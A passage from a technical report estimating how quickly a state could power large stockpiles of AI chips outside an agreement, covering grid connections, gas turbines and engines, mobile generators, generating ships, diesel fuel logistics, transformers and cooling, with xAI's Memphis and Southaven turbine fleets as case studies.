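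A million H100s need nearly 2 GW, and few places on any grid have that much to spare. Unless the state takes over the output of a large power station or splits the fleet among many sites, it needs new high-voltage lines. Building them probably takes at least a year or two, even without permits or landowners to deal with, because crews have to put up towers along the whole route and large transformers are slow to make.

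Commercial waiting times therefore overstate the delay for a state with a strong grid, by a factor of five or more at the middle size. They can understate it for a state with a weak grid, because the Carnegie sample covers countries that attract large data centers, and the companies in it chose sites where they expected to get power. A country with regular blackouts has no spare generation for a flexible connection to use, and it may have to import every large transformer.

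A large fleet is also harder to connect to a small grid. The 3.9 GW that dropped off PJM's grid in July 2026 was about 2.5 percent of its peak demand of roughly 160 GW. On a grid with a 10 GW peak, a million H100s would be 19 percent of the total, and a single fault that switched them all off could cause a national blackout. A government in that position would have to either strengthen the whole grid before running the fleet at full power or keep the chips off the grid and build power plants for them.

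## Building gas turbines, engines and fuel cells on site

A data center with its own power plant can start up without a grid connection. Nearly all the plants developers are now building for this purpose burn natural gas. The owner has to wait for a factory to make the machines, for crews to install them and for a pipeline to bring the gas. Manufacturing is usually the longest wait for a large turbine, but the pipeline can take longer for small engines, which are easier to get.

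### The machines

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust past blades that turn a generator. Heavy-duty turbines are the largest type, and utilities buy most of them. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust also boils water, and the steam drives a second turbine. The second turbine raises efficiency from under 45 percent to about 60 percent, but the plant takes much longer to build. The core of a heavy-duty turbine weighs 300 to 500 tons and travels by special barge, rail car or trailer. Crews then must build the foundations, the boiler, the steam turbine and its cooling system.

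Industrial turbines work the same way but are small enough for ordinary trucks to carry and ordinary construction crews to install. Piston engines work like a car's, though an 11 MW unit can be 14 meters long. Medium-speed engines are larger than high-speed engines, which resemble the diesel generators that many data centers keep for backup. Engines need far less of the special alloys that delay turbine production, and they lose less efficiency than turbines at part load.

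Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction, without burning it. Bloom Energy, an American company, is the main supplier to data centers. Its units need little more than concrete pads and wiring, and they emit little air pollution, which makes permits easier to get. They cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, about twice as much as engines or turbines, and at the end of 2025 the largest plants in operation were only tens of megawatts.

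The table combines the makers' 2026 statements on heavy-duty turbines with lead times from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a SemiAnalysis study that Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel published at the end of 2025. The efficiencies are typical values.

| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Wait for the factory | Work on site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | 80 to over 400 MW | about 60% | 3 to 5 years or more | 18–30 months |
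| Industrial turbine | 5–50 MW | 33–40% | 1–3 years | weeks to a few months |
| Medium-speed engine | 7–20 MW | 45–50% | 12–18 months | up to 10 months |
| High-speed engine | 3–5 MW | 42–46% | 12–18 months | weeks |
| Fuel cell | 0.325 MW | 54–63% | – | weeks |

The table lists no factory wait for fuel cells because the wait depends on how many orders are ahead. Bloom has said it can reach 2 GW of production a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, a 200 MW order would take about five weeks to produce if Bloom had no other customers.

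### Why the factories are full

GE Vernova (2026), the largest American gas turbine maker, reported on October 28 that its firm orders and slot reservations, which are payments that hold a place in the production schedule, had grown from a total of 116 GW to 122 GW in three months. It expects at least 130 GW by the end of the year. Its factories recently reached a rate of 20 GW a year, at which 122 GW is about six years of work. Planned increases to 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030 will shorten that somewhat. In the second quarter the company shipped 3 GW and signed 20 GW of new orders and reservations (Jaffe, 2026, *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*). By July it was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

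Siemens Energy had 69 GW of firm orders and 26 GW of reservations in August and expected to ship 15 or 16 GW in its financial year, according to Power Magazine's *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*. The article also reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries had 80 large turbines on order, totaling 35 GW, and would typically deliver projects now under discussion in 2030 or 2031.

Published waits for gas turbines range from three years to more than five. Jaffe gives about three years, which fits Siemens Energy. In June, a Siemens Energy executive said the company was "booked out" until fiscal 2028 and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), a Mitsubishi executive put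 the wait at five years or more, up from two just after the pandemic, and said the company was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034. An analyst therefore needs to know which maker and size of machine a quoted wait describes.

Most of these waits end when the turbine leaves the factory. GE Vernova says a heavy-duty unit may need another 18 months of site work, so machines shipping in 2030 or 2031 would enter service in 2032 or 2033. Pandey and colleagues allow 24 to 30 months to build, install and test one. A new buyer ordering a large turbine at the end of 2026 would not have it running until the 2030s.

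More money does little to speed up turbine production, because manufacturers are reluctant to build factories. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, during a boom, but orders then collapsed. Between 2017 and 2022 its output fell below 10 GW a year. Pandey and colleagues report that GE Vernova and Siemens Energy are expanding inside their existing plants. Blades also limit production, because they must survive extreme heat and speed, and four companies make nearly all the Western supply, for jet engines as well as power plants.

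Smaller turbines are easier to get. Siemens Energy is doubling its yearly capacity for mid-sized turbines, from about 50 units in fiscal 2025 to about 100 in fiscal 2028. Ansaldo Energia, an Italian company that had been out of the American market for more than 30 years, announced in July 2026 that it would supply eight 78 MW turbines for a Texas data center project, with the first deliveries in 2027. If it keeps to that schedule, the first turbines will arrive within 18 months of the announcement, a far shorter wait than the big three quote for their large turbines.

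Caterpillar makes piston engines and, through its subsidiary Solar Turbines, industrial turbines. It plans to double engine output and multiply turbine output by 2.5 between 2024 and 2030, but Solar's production averaged only about 600 MW a year from 2020 to 2024. Wärtsilä, a Finnish maker of ship engines, had signed 800 MW of American data center contracts by the end of 2025 and was expanding only gradually.

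### A 200 MW plant for 100,000 H100s

The table lists the minimum number of units needed to carry 200 MW, a unit count that includes spares, and the gas burned at full load. Pandey and colleagues designed the engine fleet with spares.

| Machine | Fewest units | Units with spares | Installed capacity with spares | Gas per day (million cubic feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440 MW heavy-duty turbine, combined cycle | 1 | 2 | 880 MW | 30 or more |
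| 78 MW turbine | 3 | 5 | 390 MW | 47 |
| 16.5 MW industrial turbine | 13 | 15 | 248 MW | about 50 |
| 11 MW engine | 19 | 26 | 286 MW | 35–39 |
| 4.5 MW engine | 45 | 50–53 | 225–239 MW | 38–42 |
| Fuel cell | 616 | about 680 | 221 MW | 28–32 |

The largest turbines are too big for this fleet. A single 440 MW unit would run at less than half its capacity, where turbines are less efficient, and if it stopped, so would every chip. Very large turbines make more sense for a million H100s, which need about 2 GW. Supplying that with 5 MW engines would take about 500 engines, including spares, and crews would have to service almost 40 a week.

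In the 26-engine design, 23 engines run at about 80 percent of capacity and three are spares that cover for engines under maintenance. If a running engine fails, the others increase their output slightly. At $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the plant costs around half a billion dollars, much less than the chips.

A state that only wanted to train a model could leave out most of the spares, since a training run can resume after an outage. Pandey and colleagues note that xAI and Crusoe avoided overbuilding the plants for their training clusters. With 19 engines and no spares, one breakdown would cut the site's power by about 5 percent until the engine was repaired. Engines need minor servicing about every 2,000 hours, and a 17-day run lasts just over 400. Needing seven fewer engines would help if the state were waiting for engines.

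### Gas, and why the pipeline can come last

A plant running at 200 MW for a day generates 4,800 MWh, or about 16.4 billion British thermal units (Btu). A turbine with an efficiency of 39 percent must burn gas containing 42 billion Btu to produce that. A cubic foot of gas supplies about 935 Btu of usable heat, so the plant needs 45 million cubic feet (1.3 million cubic meters) a day, roughly what 250,000 American homes use in a day.

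Gas companies usually bill at about 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, which includes heat that leaves the plant in water vapor. Turbine makers exclude that heat when they quote efficiency. An analyst who mixes the two conventions will underestimate the gas a plant needs by about a tenth.

Gas use is proportional to power, so 10,000 H100s on the same kind of turbine need about 4.5 million cubic feet a day, and a million H100s need about 450 million cubic feet a day. A 10^26 FLOP training run on H100s uses about 76,000 MWh, or roughly 710 million cubic feet of gas, which would cost only a few million dollars at ordinary American prices. But a site may lack a pipe that can deliver the gas fast enough.

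Turbines make supplying gas harder because they inject fuel into compressed air, which requires gas at several hundred pounds per square inch. Mains under city streets operate at much lower pressure. A turbine plant therefore needs a branch from a long-distance transmission pipeline, with a metering station and often its own compressors. Engines and fuel cells accept gas at low pressure, but few local mains have 45 million cubic feet a day to spare.

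Crews can lay a few miles of ten-inch pipe, wide enough for this flow, in months. Surveys, land acquisition and permits commonly bring the total to a year or two. If other customers have already contracted for all of the transmission line's capacity, its owner has to add compressors or a second line, which can take three years or more. Manufacturers also sell industrial turbines to drive pipeline compressors, so the compressors may come from the same busy factories as the generators.

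A government could take land by decree and order other gas users to cut back, leaving mainly the digging, welding and pressure testing. These powers would help most at a site next to a large pipeline. Supplying the plant by road is possible but awkward, because 45 million cubic feet a day is about 55 tanker loads of liquefied gas. Some turbines, including Ansaldo's 78 MW model, can also burn oil. At full load, 200 MW of them would use about 1.3 million liters a day.

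### Plants that companies have built or ordered

Crusoe's plant at OpenAI's Abilene campus has ten turbines rated at 360 MW in total. Five are Titan 350 industrial turbines from Solar, and five are aeroderivatives, which are adapted from jet engines and can be installed faster. Together they could power only about 30% of the finished campus. They were meant as bridge power, to run the first buildings until the grid connection was finished and to serve as backup afterward. Crusoe had applied for the plant's air permit by January 2025. The campus's 13 months to first power therefore doesn't show how long a gas plant takes to build.

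Meta's power plant in New Albany, Ohio, which the pipeline company Williams is building, seems to use whatever equipment was available. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* lists 15 industrial turbines of three models and 15 small engines, with a combined capacity of 306 MW for a 200 MW load. The turbines made by Solar total about 218 MW, more than a third of what the company made in an average year from 2020 to 2024. In early 2025, Williams planned to finish this plant and a second one of the same size in the second half of 2026.

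| Plant | Machines | Capacity | Ordered or announced | First power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South, Ohio (Meta) | 15 turbines, 15 engines | 306 MW | early 2025 | planned for the second half of 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas (Oracle and OpenAI) | high-speed engines | 2,300 MW | October 2025 | – |
| Pacifico Energy project, Texas | eight 78 MW turbines | 624 MW | July 2026 | first turbine deliveries in 2027 |
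| GW Ranch, Texas (Pacifico) | small and large turbines | up to 7,650 MW permitted | – | planned for early 2027; up to 1 GW installed in 2028 |
| Fort Spunky, Texas (Pacifico) | gas generation | 432 MW | – | planned for 2028 |

Developers' schedules are often optimistic, and a plant can start generating power years before it reaches full capacity. Power Magazine reports that Pacifico expects GW Ranch to pass 5 GW only by 2031.

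Permits have held up several projects. Air permits for on-site plants can take a year or more even in Texas, and by late 2025 permitting for a gas plant had delayed one of the gigawatt-scale sites that Oracle is developing for OpenAI. xAI could not get approval fast enough in Tennessee, so it put the power plant for its second Memphis site across the state line in Mississippi. Trouble getting equipment has stopped other projects. In early 2025 the French utility Engie withdrew two planned Texas gas plants from a state loan program, citing difficulty obtaining equipment. Those plants were meant for the grid, but their equipment would have come from the same factories that supply on-site plants.

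### What changes when a state is the buyer

A government that controls a turbine factory can go to the front of its queue, as it can with a grid connection. The 3 GW of turbines that GE Vernova shipped in one quarter would run about 1.5 million H100s at 1.9 kW each, and Siemens Energy shipped 6 GW in a quarter. If the US or German government took over finished machines, the wait for the factory could fall from years to weeks. The start date would then depend on the work on site, which takes up to ten months for medium-sized engines and a year and a half or more for heavy-duty turbines. A government could also run a large turbine without the steam stage. This burns more gas, but for a short training run that matters far less than the months saved by not building the steam equipment.

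Only some governments have this option. GE Vernova builds heavy-duty turbines in South Carolina, and Solar, Caterpillar and Bloom are also American. Siemens Energy makes turbines in Germany and Sweden, Mitsubishi in Japan, Ansaldo in Italy and Doosan in South Korea. Most large gas engines come from Finland, Germany, Austria, Norway and the United States. China builds large turbines with foreign partners, has its own 50 MW model and makes many gas engines. Russia and Iran build turbines too, though Russia spent decades developing a 110 MW design.

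Other governments can be cut off from buying turbines. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, European sanctions barred sales of turbines for use there. Four turbines that Siemens had sold for a plant in southern Russia turned up in Crimea in 2017, and Siemens then halted deliveries of power equipment to state-controlled Russian customers. An embargo can therefore stop new orders even if it fails to control machines already in the country. It also stops spare parts, but that matters little for a run of a few weeks, since turbines go years between major overhauls.

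An analyst should therefore first count the machines already inside the country. A state can take over units that its own utilities have on order or in storage, or install the chips beside a gas plant that is already running. Retired plants are worth checking because they often still have a pipeline, cooling water and a transformer yard, though a turbine stripped for parts may take longer to revive than a new engine takes to install. Refurbished industrial turbines can arrive in under 12 months, and Fermi America, a Texas developer, is getting its power this way.

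A state could also have ordered turbines years before an agreement existed and kept them unused. The 2031 delivery dates would then overstate the warning time by several years. Makers' delivery records would help show whether a state had done this, because only about a dozen companies supply most of the world's larger units.

A state with engines or industrial turbines in hand and a gas transmission pipeline nearby could probably have a 200 MW plant running in three to ten months. If it had to order new engines, 15 to 24 months is more realistic. A 2 GW plant would take at least 18 months even with the turbines in hand, and a state that had to buy them new would wait into the 2030s. A state with no domestic maker, no machines in reserve and no friendly supplier cannot build plants this way fast enough to be useful.

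## Bringing in mobile and emergency generators

Some companies keep generators on trailers, in shipping containers or on ships and rent them to utilities after storms and breakdowns. The generators can start within days or weeks of reaching a site, and they avoid the grid queue and most of the construction that a permanent gas plant needs. The wait for power depends mainly on whether enough of them are available.

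### Unit sizes and setup times

GE Vernova's two main aeroderivative turbines, which are compact machines adapted from jet engines, produce about 34 and 57 MW. GE advertises a version of the smaller one that arrives in ten modules, up to 95 percent assembled. According to Pandey and colleagues, crews usually install such machines in two to four weeks, but buyers first wait 18 to 36 months for the factory to supply them.

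Manufacturers also put turbines on trailers. GE's TM2500 is rated at 20 to 30 MW depending on the model generation, Mitsubishi's FT8 at 30 MW, and Solar's SMT-130, an industrial turbine, at 16 MW. In a press release, GE (2017) said a TM2500 could be commissioned in "days", while the rental company APR Energy promises power in as little as 30 days. The longer figure probably includes transport and the fuel and electrical connections.

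| Machine | Size of one unit | Arrival to power | Main limit on supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| New aeroderivative turbine | 34–57 MW | 2–4 weeks | factory wait of 18–36 months |
| Trailer-mounted turbine | 16–30 MW | days to a month | small rental fleets in heavy demand |
| Truck-mounted gas engine | 3–5 MW | days to weeks | small rental fleets in heavy demand |
| Diesel set | 1–3 MW | days | fuel deliveries |
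| Generating ship | 30–470 MW | weeks | about 40 ships, and few suitable ports |

### How many are free

APR Energy owns one of the world's largest fleets of mobile turbines, totaling a little over 1 GW, according to Latitude Media's *What to know about Elon Musk's billion dollar turbine deal* (2026). The whole fleet could run about half a million H100s. Musk bought the company in mid-May 2026 for about $1 billion, so other customers may no longer be able to rent from it.

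Competition for the remaining generators is strong. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted 46 planned American data centers, totaling 56 GW, that intend to generate their own power. Many are turning to truck-mounted generators, aeroderivatives and refurbished turbines because new large turbines take too long to obtain. The Texas developer Fermi America has leased GE turbines from a mobile-power company, according to Power Technology's *Fermi America leases GE turbines for Texas HyperGrid project*.

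New production adds a few gigawatts a year. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) reported that GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivative units in the second quarter of 2026, or 2 to 3.5 GW depending on the models. Other companies are trying to convert airliner engines into generators. FTAI, an engine-leasing and repair company, controls more than 1,000 CFM56s, the engine on many older Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s, and plans to turn them into 25 MW power units. ConstructConnect cites FTAI's projection of more than 100 units a year, or 2.5 GW, once the factories are at full production.

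A rebuilt jet engine still needs a generator, and generators have their own delivery schedules. Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, is also designing a turbine for data centers and has ordered 31 generators totaling 1.3 GW. Deliveries run from mid-2026 through 2028, according to Boom's *Baker Hughes Secures 1.21 Gigawatt Generator Order*. A government with a large air force has plenty of spare jet engines, but converting them without an existing production line would probably take longer than buying piston engines.

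### xAI in Memphis

xAI, Musk's AI company, started two large clusters on mobile power, and the disputes that followed put many of the dates and turbine counts on public record. When it began work on Colossus 1 in Memphis in June 2024, the site had an 8 MW grid connection, enough for about 4,000 H100s. By June 12, a week after the public announcement, the site had at least 16 gas turbines with a capacity of 105 MW, according to Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, in a letter to Musk. xAI can hardly have found and moved them all in a week, and local officials had been negotiating with the company for months. The 122 days it took to get 100,000 H100s running therefore leave out some of the preparation.

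xAI did not buy these first machines. It rented turbines from Solaris Energy Infrastructure and also used 34 truck-mounted systems with gas engines from VoltaGrid, Pandey and colleagues report. The substation for its 150 MW grid supply came into service in May 2025, and until then the generators carried most of the load.

Aerial photographs taken on April 9, 2025 showed that the number of turbines had grown to 35, according to *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, a timeline by the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents xAI's opponents in court. The photographs rule out Pallone's account, which dates the growth to 35 after June 2025. The law center put the turbines' combined capacity at about 420 MW, according to *Elon Musk's xAI powering its facility in Memphis with 'illegal' generators*, a Guardian article reposted by e-mc2.gr.

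xAI had no air permit for any of them. The county health department held that temporary turbines needed none. In January 2025 the company applied to run 15 turbines permanently, with a capacity of nearly 250 MW according to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, and the department approved the permit on July 2. Two weeks earlier the law center had given notice that the NAACP, the civil rights organization, intended to sue. xAI then removed every turbine the permit did not cover.

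### xAI in Southaven

The second cluster, Colossus 2, gets its power from Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. An xAI subsidiary called MZX Tech bought the site of a former Duke Energy power plant there on July 16, 2025, and the first turbines arrived on August 1. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with MZX Tech, lists every mobile turbine's model, capacity and arrival date. The Southaven rows below are totals from this list.

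| Date | Site | Turbines | Rated capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2024 | Memphis | at least 16 | 105 |
| April 9, 2025 | Memphis | 35 | about 420 |
| August 29, 2025 | Southaven | 18 | 405 |
| January 6, 2026 | Southaven | 27 | 576 |
| May 9, 2026 | Southaven | 58 | 1,461 |
| July 15, 2026 | Southaven | 69 | 1,776 |

The first 405 MW arrived within four weeks, six weeks after the land purchase. In the spring of 2026, 31 turbines totaling 885 MW arrived in 46 days. In local conditions on a mild day, the full fleet should produce about 1,700 MW, enough to run 900,000 H100s with no spare generators. In under a year, one company therefore assembled nearly enough mobile power for the largest stockpile considered here.

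These dates are when the turbines reached the site, not when each was ordered or started. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had committed more than $2.8 billion to gas turbines. A consultant for xAI told the state on August 18, 2025 that 13 turbines would be running by early September. The former power plant may also have left a gas supply and grid equipment on the site.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that it would treat turbines on trailers as "mobile sources", exempt from air permits if each stayed no more than a year. But in January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule that treats even portable turbines as stationary sources. The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act on April 14 over the first 27 turbines, and on May 6 it asked the court to shut them down while the case proceeds. The NAACP also wants pollution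 controls and fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

On June 15 the Justice Department asked the court to let it intervene and to dismiss the case, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten national security because the military uses xAI's model, Grok. The court refused on October 19. Moltzen (2026) then reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the department had filed a claim against the NAACP itself, seeking a declaration that it could end the suit.

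On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the suit and held that the Southaven plant is not a mobile source. She wrote that the state had told xAI it was exempt, but that the court was not bound by the state's view (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

A separate permit covers the permanent 41-turbine, 1.2 GW plant that will replace the mobile turbines. The state issued it in March 2026, and its permit board upheld it at a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). Because supply problems have delayed some of the permanent turbines, the July 30 settlement lets 13 of the Solar units stay beyond their year, until December 31, 2026. It also bars new mobile turbines.

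SuperTalk reported that 11 of the 69 turbines had shut down within weeks of the settlement. The schedule allows the other 58, together rated at 1,486 MW, to run into mid-December, and 42 to keep running after the end of the year. The last must stop by July 2027, a date the company, now named SpaceXSI, confirms in *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026).

Lawsuits and permit disputes have thus done little so far to slow Colossus 2, and a government could exempt itself from the same rules from the start. Getting as many generators would be much harder, because xAI had billions of dollars to spend and was renting and buying in the country with the largest market for mobile power. A state that already owned 400 MW of trailer-mounted turbines could plausibly match xAI's first six weeks at Southaven, but a state that had to get them abroad, in competition with American data centers, could not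 count on doing so.

### What governments have managed in emergencies

After the March 2011 earthquake, Japan's largest utility, TEPCO, recovered most of its lost capacity by repairing and restarting its own power stations. Imported machines filled part of the gap. APR Energy's *Our Story & Mission* puts the company's contribution at 203 MW, enough for about 107,000 H100s. Thailand's state utility dismantled two of its own gas turbines, of about 120 MW each, and lent them to TEPCO. Japan had sympathetic neighbors and one of the world's largest turbine makers at home. A government that had just broken an AI agreement would be unlikely to get such a loan, but it could dismantle its own turbines and move them between regions.

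South Australia used mobile turbines as a stopgap in 2017, after blackouts the year before. On August 1, GE and APR Energy announced that they would supply more than 250 MW of trailer-mounted turbines before the southern summer, about four months later. That schedule is a useful benchmark for an ordinary government order when a supplier has machines ready and nobody objects to the sale.

Egypt ran a much larger program, which its electricity ministry set up to add about 3.6 GW before the summer of 2015, after a year of daily power cuts. GE said its share was 2.6 GW, from a mix of trailer-mounted and larger turbines, under contracts made around the end of 2014. That much power would run more than 1.3 million H100s, and Egypt got it in well under a year. But Egypt depended on one American manufacturer that had spare production when turbine demand was weak. An order of that size today would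 wait several years, and a government under sanctions could not place it.

Ukraine has been short of power despite willing donors. Russian strikes had destroyed about 9 GW of its generating capacity by June 2024, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then set a goal of adding up to 1 GW of gas capacity that year. Donated machines came in small sizes. In early 2023 the American aid agency USAID delivered one 28 MW mobile gas turbine, enough for about 15,000 H100s. Ukraine also imported more than 600,000 generators in 2022, by its government's count, but most were small sets for homes and shops. Thousands of these would be a poor way to power a single cluster, because operators would have to synchronize, fuel and repair them all.

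Larger donations took longer to deliver. Lithuania gave Ukraine a retired thermal power plant, and the European Commission reported in 2025 that moving its parts had taken 149 shipments over 11 months. Ukraine had to disperse and protect whatever it received, which a state at peace would not have to do. Even so, its experience suggests that aid alone would not supply 200 MW at one site within a few months.

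Russia's use of mobile turbines in Crimea is a closer match for a state acting alone. In 2014 it moved 13 trailer-mounted turbines, of about 22.5 MW each, to the peninsula in case Ukraine cut off the electricity. A Russian state company had bought the American-designed machines years earlier, so later sanctions could not block the purchase. When saboteurs in Ukraine blew up the power lines to Crimea in November 2015, the turbines helped keep essential services running. Their combined 290 MW would run about 150,000 H100s. A count of the turbines already inside a country should therefore include mobile ones.

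### Generating ships

A generating ship carries engines or turbines and connects to the grid at a port. Karpowership, a Turkish company, owns most of the world's fleet, about 40 ships with several gigawatts of total capacity. The smallest produce around 30 MW and the largest 470 MW, enough to power about 250,000 H100s. Most use piston engines that can burn heavy fuel oil or gas.

Karpowership advertises delivery within about a month, but its contracts have often taken longer. Ghana signed an agreement for 450 MW in 2014, and the first ship, with about 225 MW, arrived in late 2015. South Africa chose the company in 2021 to supply 1,220 MW from three ports, but disputes over environmental approval kept the ships from connecting for years. A government in a hurry could settle such disputes by decree. It would still need a free berth, a high-voltage line from the dock, regular fuel deliveries,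 and either chips near the port or a grid that could carry the power to them.

The owner of a rented generating ship can also cut off its power. Karpowership switched off its two ships in Lebanon in 2021 over unpaid bills. If a state had broken an agreement, other governments could press Turkey to have the ships leave, and the state would then have to seize them to keep the power. A landlocked country could use generating ships only with a neighbor's help.

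### Diesel

Diesel generators are the easiest to find. A large one produces 2 to 3 MW, so supplying 200 MW takes about 100 of the 2 MW size, or perhaps 120 with spares. Data centers own many of them for backup, and in July 2026, 3.9 GW of data center load in the PJM region switched to backup power. A government could order owners to give some up. It might also place accelerators in buildings whose generators already match the load, though backup generators are not designed to run at full power for months.

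The main difficulty is fuel. A liter of diesel contains about 10 kWh of energy, and a good engine turns about 40 percent of that into electricity, or 4 kWh. A 200 MW site uses 4,800 MWh a day:

4,800,000 kWh ÷ 4 kWh per liter = 1.2 million liters a day

A road tanker holds about 30,000 liters, so the site needs 40 deliveries a day, or one every 36 minutes. The next table applies this calculation to the three stockpiles, assuming 1.9 kW per H100 and a training run at 35 percent utilization.

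| H100s running | Power (MW) | Diesel per day (liters) | Tankers per day | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 19 | 114,000 | 4 | 167 |
| 100,000 | 190 | 1.1 million | 38 | 17 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,900 | 11.4 million | 380 | 1.7 |

Each of the three runs burns 19 million liters, or about 630 tanker loads. At a dollar a liter, the fuel costs $19 million, roughly a third of the $57 million it would cost to rent the chips for the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, burns 190,000 liters, or six or seven tanker loads.

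Ten thousand H100s can run on diesel for months, because they need about four tankers a day, which many factories and mines already receive. A hundred thousand can run for a few weeks, long enough for a 10^26 FLOP run, if the state sets aside enough trucks or brings the fuel by rail. A train of 50 tank cars carries about 3.5 million liters, or three days' supply. The state could also store fuel in advance. A single large refinery tank would hold 19 million liters, or about 16 days' supply.

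Supplying 200 MW from diesel generators for a year would take about 440 million liters of fuel, or 14,600 tanker loads. It would cost over $400 million, several times the price of the same electricity from most grids. With those demands, gas or a grid connection is worth waiting for, so diesel is better suited to starting a cluster while crews finish a permanent supply.

Powering a million H100s would take about 950 of the 2 MW generators, and a diesel tanker would have to unload every four minutes. In principle the run would take less than two days, but no state would install 950 generators for two days, and keeping the chips running afterward would use 11.4 million liters of diesel a day. For a state with that many chips, diesel is plausible only for powering the first few tens of thousands.

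Sanctions affect diesel supplies unevenly. Russia and Iran refine their own diesel, and generating 200 MW would take about 7,500 barrels a day, a small share of what either country uses. A state that imports most of its fuel could run a 10,000-chip site from existing stocks, but under an oil embargo a 200 MW site would be competing for fuel with trucks, farms and the army within weeks.

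## Transformers, cooling and buildings between the supply and the chips

A site with a 200-megawatt supply cannot run its chips until it has equipment to lower the voltage, distribute the power among the racks and remove the heat. Manufacturers take months or years to deliver some of this equipment. How long a state waits depends on the kind of power supply it chose, the generation of its chips and what it bought in advance.

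### From the substation to the rack

According to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a substation lowers the voltage from more than 100,000 volts on long-distance lines to roughly 13,800 volts, the level at which a modern data center takes its power.

The high-voltage transformer in the substation usually has the longest wait, and a 200 MW site needs two or three. Tuddenham's *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (2026) reports that over four years, American lead times rose from about six months to more than two years. Wood Mackenzie's survey *Making the connection* (2025) put the average at 128 weeks in mid-2025. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) gives over 12 months for most units and over 24 for the largest, while The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest. These figures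 cover different sizes and markets, so an analyst needs to know the unit's size and the buyer's country before using any of them.

Transformers are slow to make partly because manufacturers build most of them to order. Yao and Dvorkin (2026) note in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* that designs vary with voltage, cooling and local rules, so a spare from one substation may not fit another. Only one American mill makes the special steel for the cores. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that a single small part can hold up a whole transformer. Suppliers quote lead times of three to five years for the insulated connectors on one German company's tap changers, the parts that adjust a transformer's voltage.

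The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, Zhao reports in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Knuhtsen and colleagues say GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked three to four years ahead on their main lines, and that American data centers are quietly buying from Chinese makers. Hitachi's new plant in Virginia should open in 2028.

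Yao and Dvorkin estimate that if demand grows quickly, the United States will be about 28 percent short of transformers, converters and backup power systems by 2030, with copper running short first. Manufacturers keep their factory capacity private, so Yao and Dvorkin inferred the shortfall from supplies of raw materials. This makes the percentage less reliable than the lead times.

A state can avoid buying a new large transformer by generating power on site or by using a Bitcoin mine or factory that already has a substation. Turbines and big engines usually generate at 11,000 to 15,000 volts, which a site can send directly to its halls. Both kinds of site still need pad-mounted transformers, the metal boxes beside each building that lower the voltage. A 200 MW site needs about 85 of a common 2.5 MW size, and 10,000 H100s need about nine. The wait for three-phase models rose from 30 to 46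 weeks in a single quarter of 2025, but utilities own many of them, and a government could requisition some.

Published estimates of the wait for switchgear also differ. Wood Mackenzie's average was 44 weeks, while Power Peak Digest, citing Rystad, gives 24 to 32 weeks for standard medium-voltage systems. McKinsey's *The $7 trillion data center build-out* says the wait in North America can reach 80 weeks. Linesight, a construction consultancy, puts the wait there for most switchgear, backup batteries and distribution units in the range of the low 30s to 40 weeks.

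| Equipment | Wait for a new order | Market and date |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer from a power plant to a transmission line | 143 weeks | US, mid-2025 |
| Transformer from a transmission line to the site | 128 weeks on average, 3–5 years for the largest | US, 2025–2026 |
| Three-phase pad-mounted transformer | 46 weeks | US, mid-2025 |
| Switchgear | 24–44 weeks, up to 80 | mostly US, 2025–2026 |
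| Backup batteries and distribution units | low 30s to 40 weeks | North America, 2026 |
| Large backup generator | 85–90 weeks | Asia-Pacific and the Gulf, 2025–2026 |

The generator figure, also from Linesight, means a state relying on diesel would have to take existing generators rather than order new ones. The state could also do without the backup batteries for a training run.

### Air, liquid and 45°C water

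Air can cool H100s in an ordinary data hall. GB200 and GB300 racks need liquid cooling on the chips, although air still removes about 20 percent of their heat. Vera Rubin racks use only liquid cooling, according to NVIDIA.

In a liquid system, coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes two common ways to release the heat outdoors. Both use a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. One connects the chiller to a tower where water evaporates, and the other blows outside air over the chiller's coils. A 120 kW rack that sends 80 percent of its heat into liquid needs about 2.3 liters of water a second if the water warms by 10°C on its way through.

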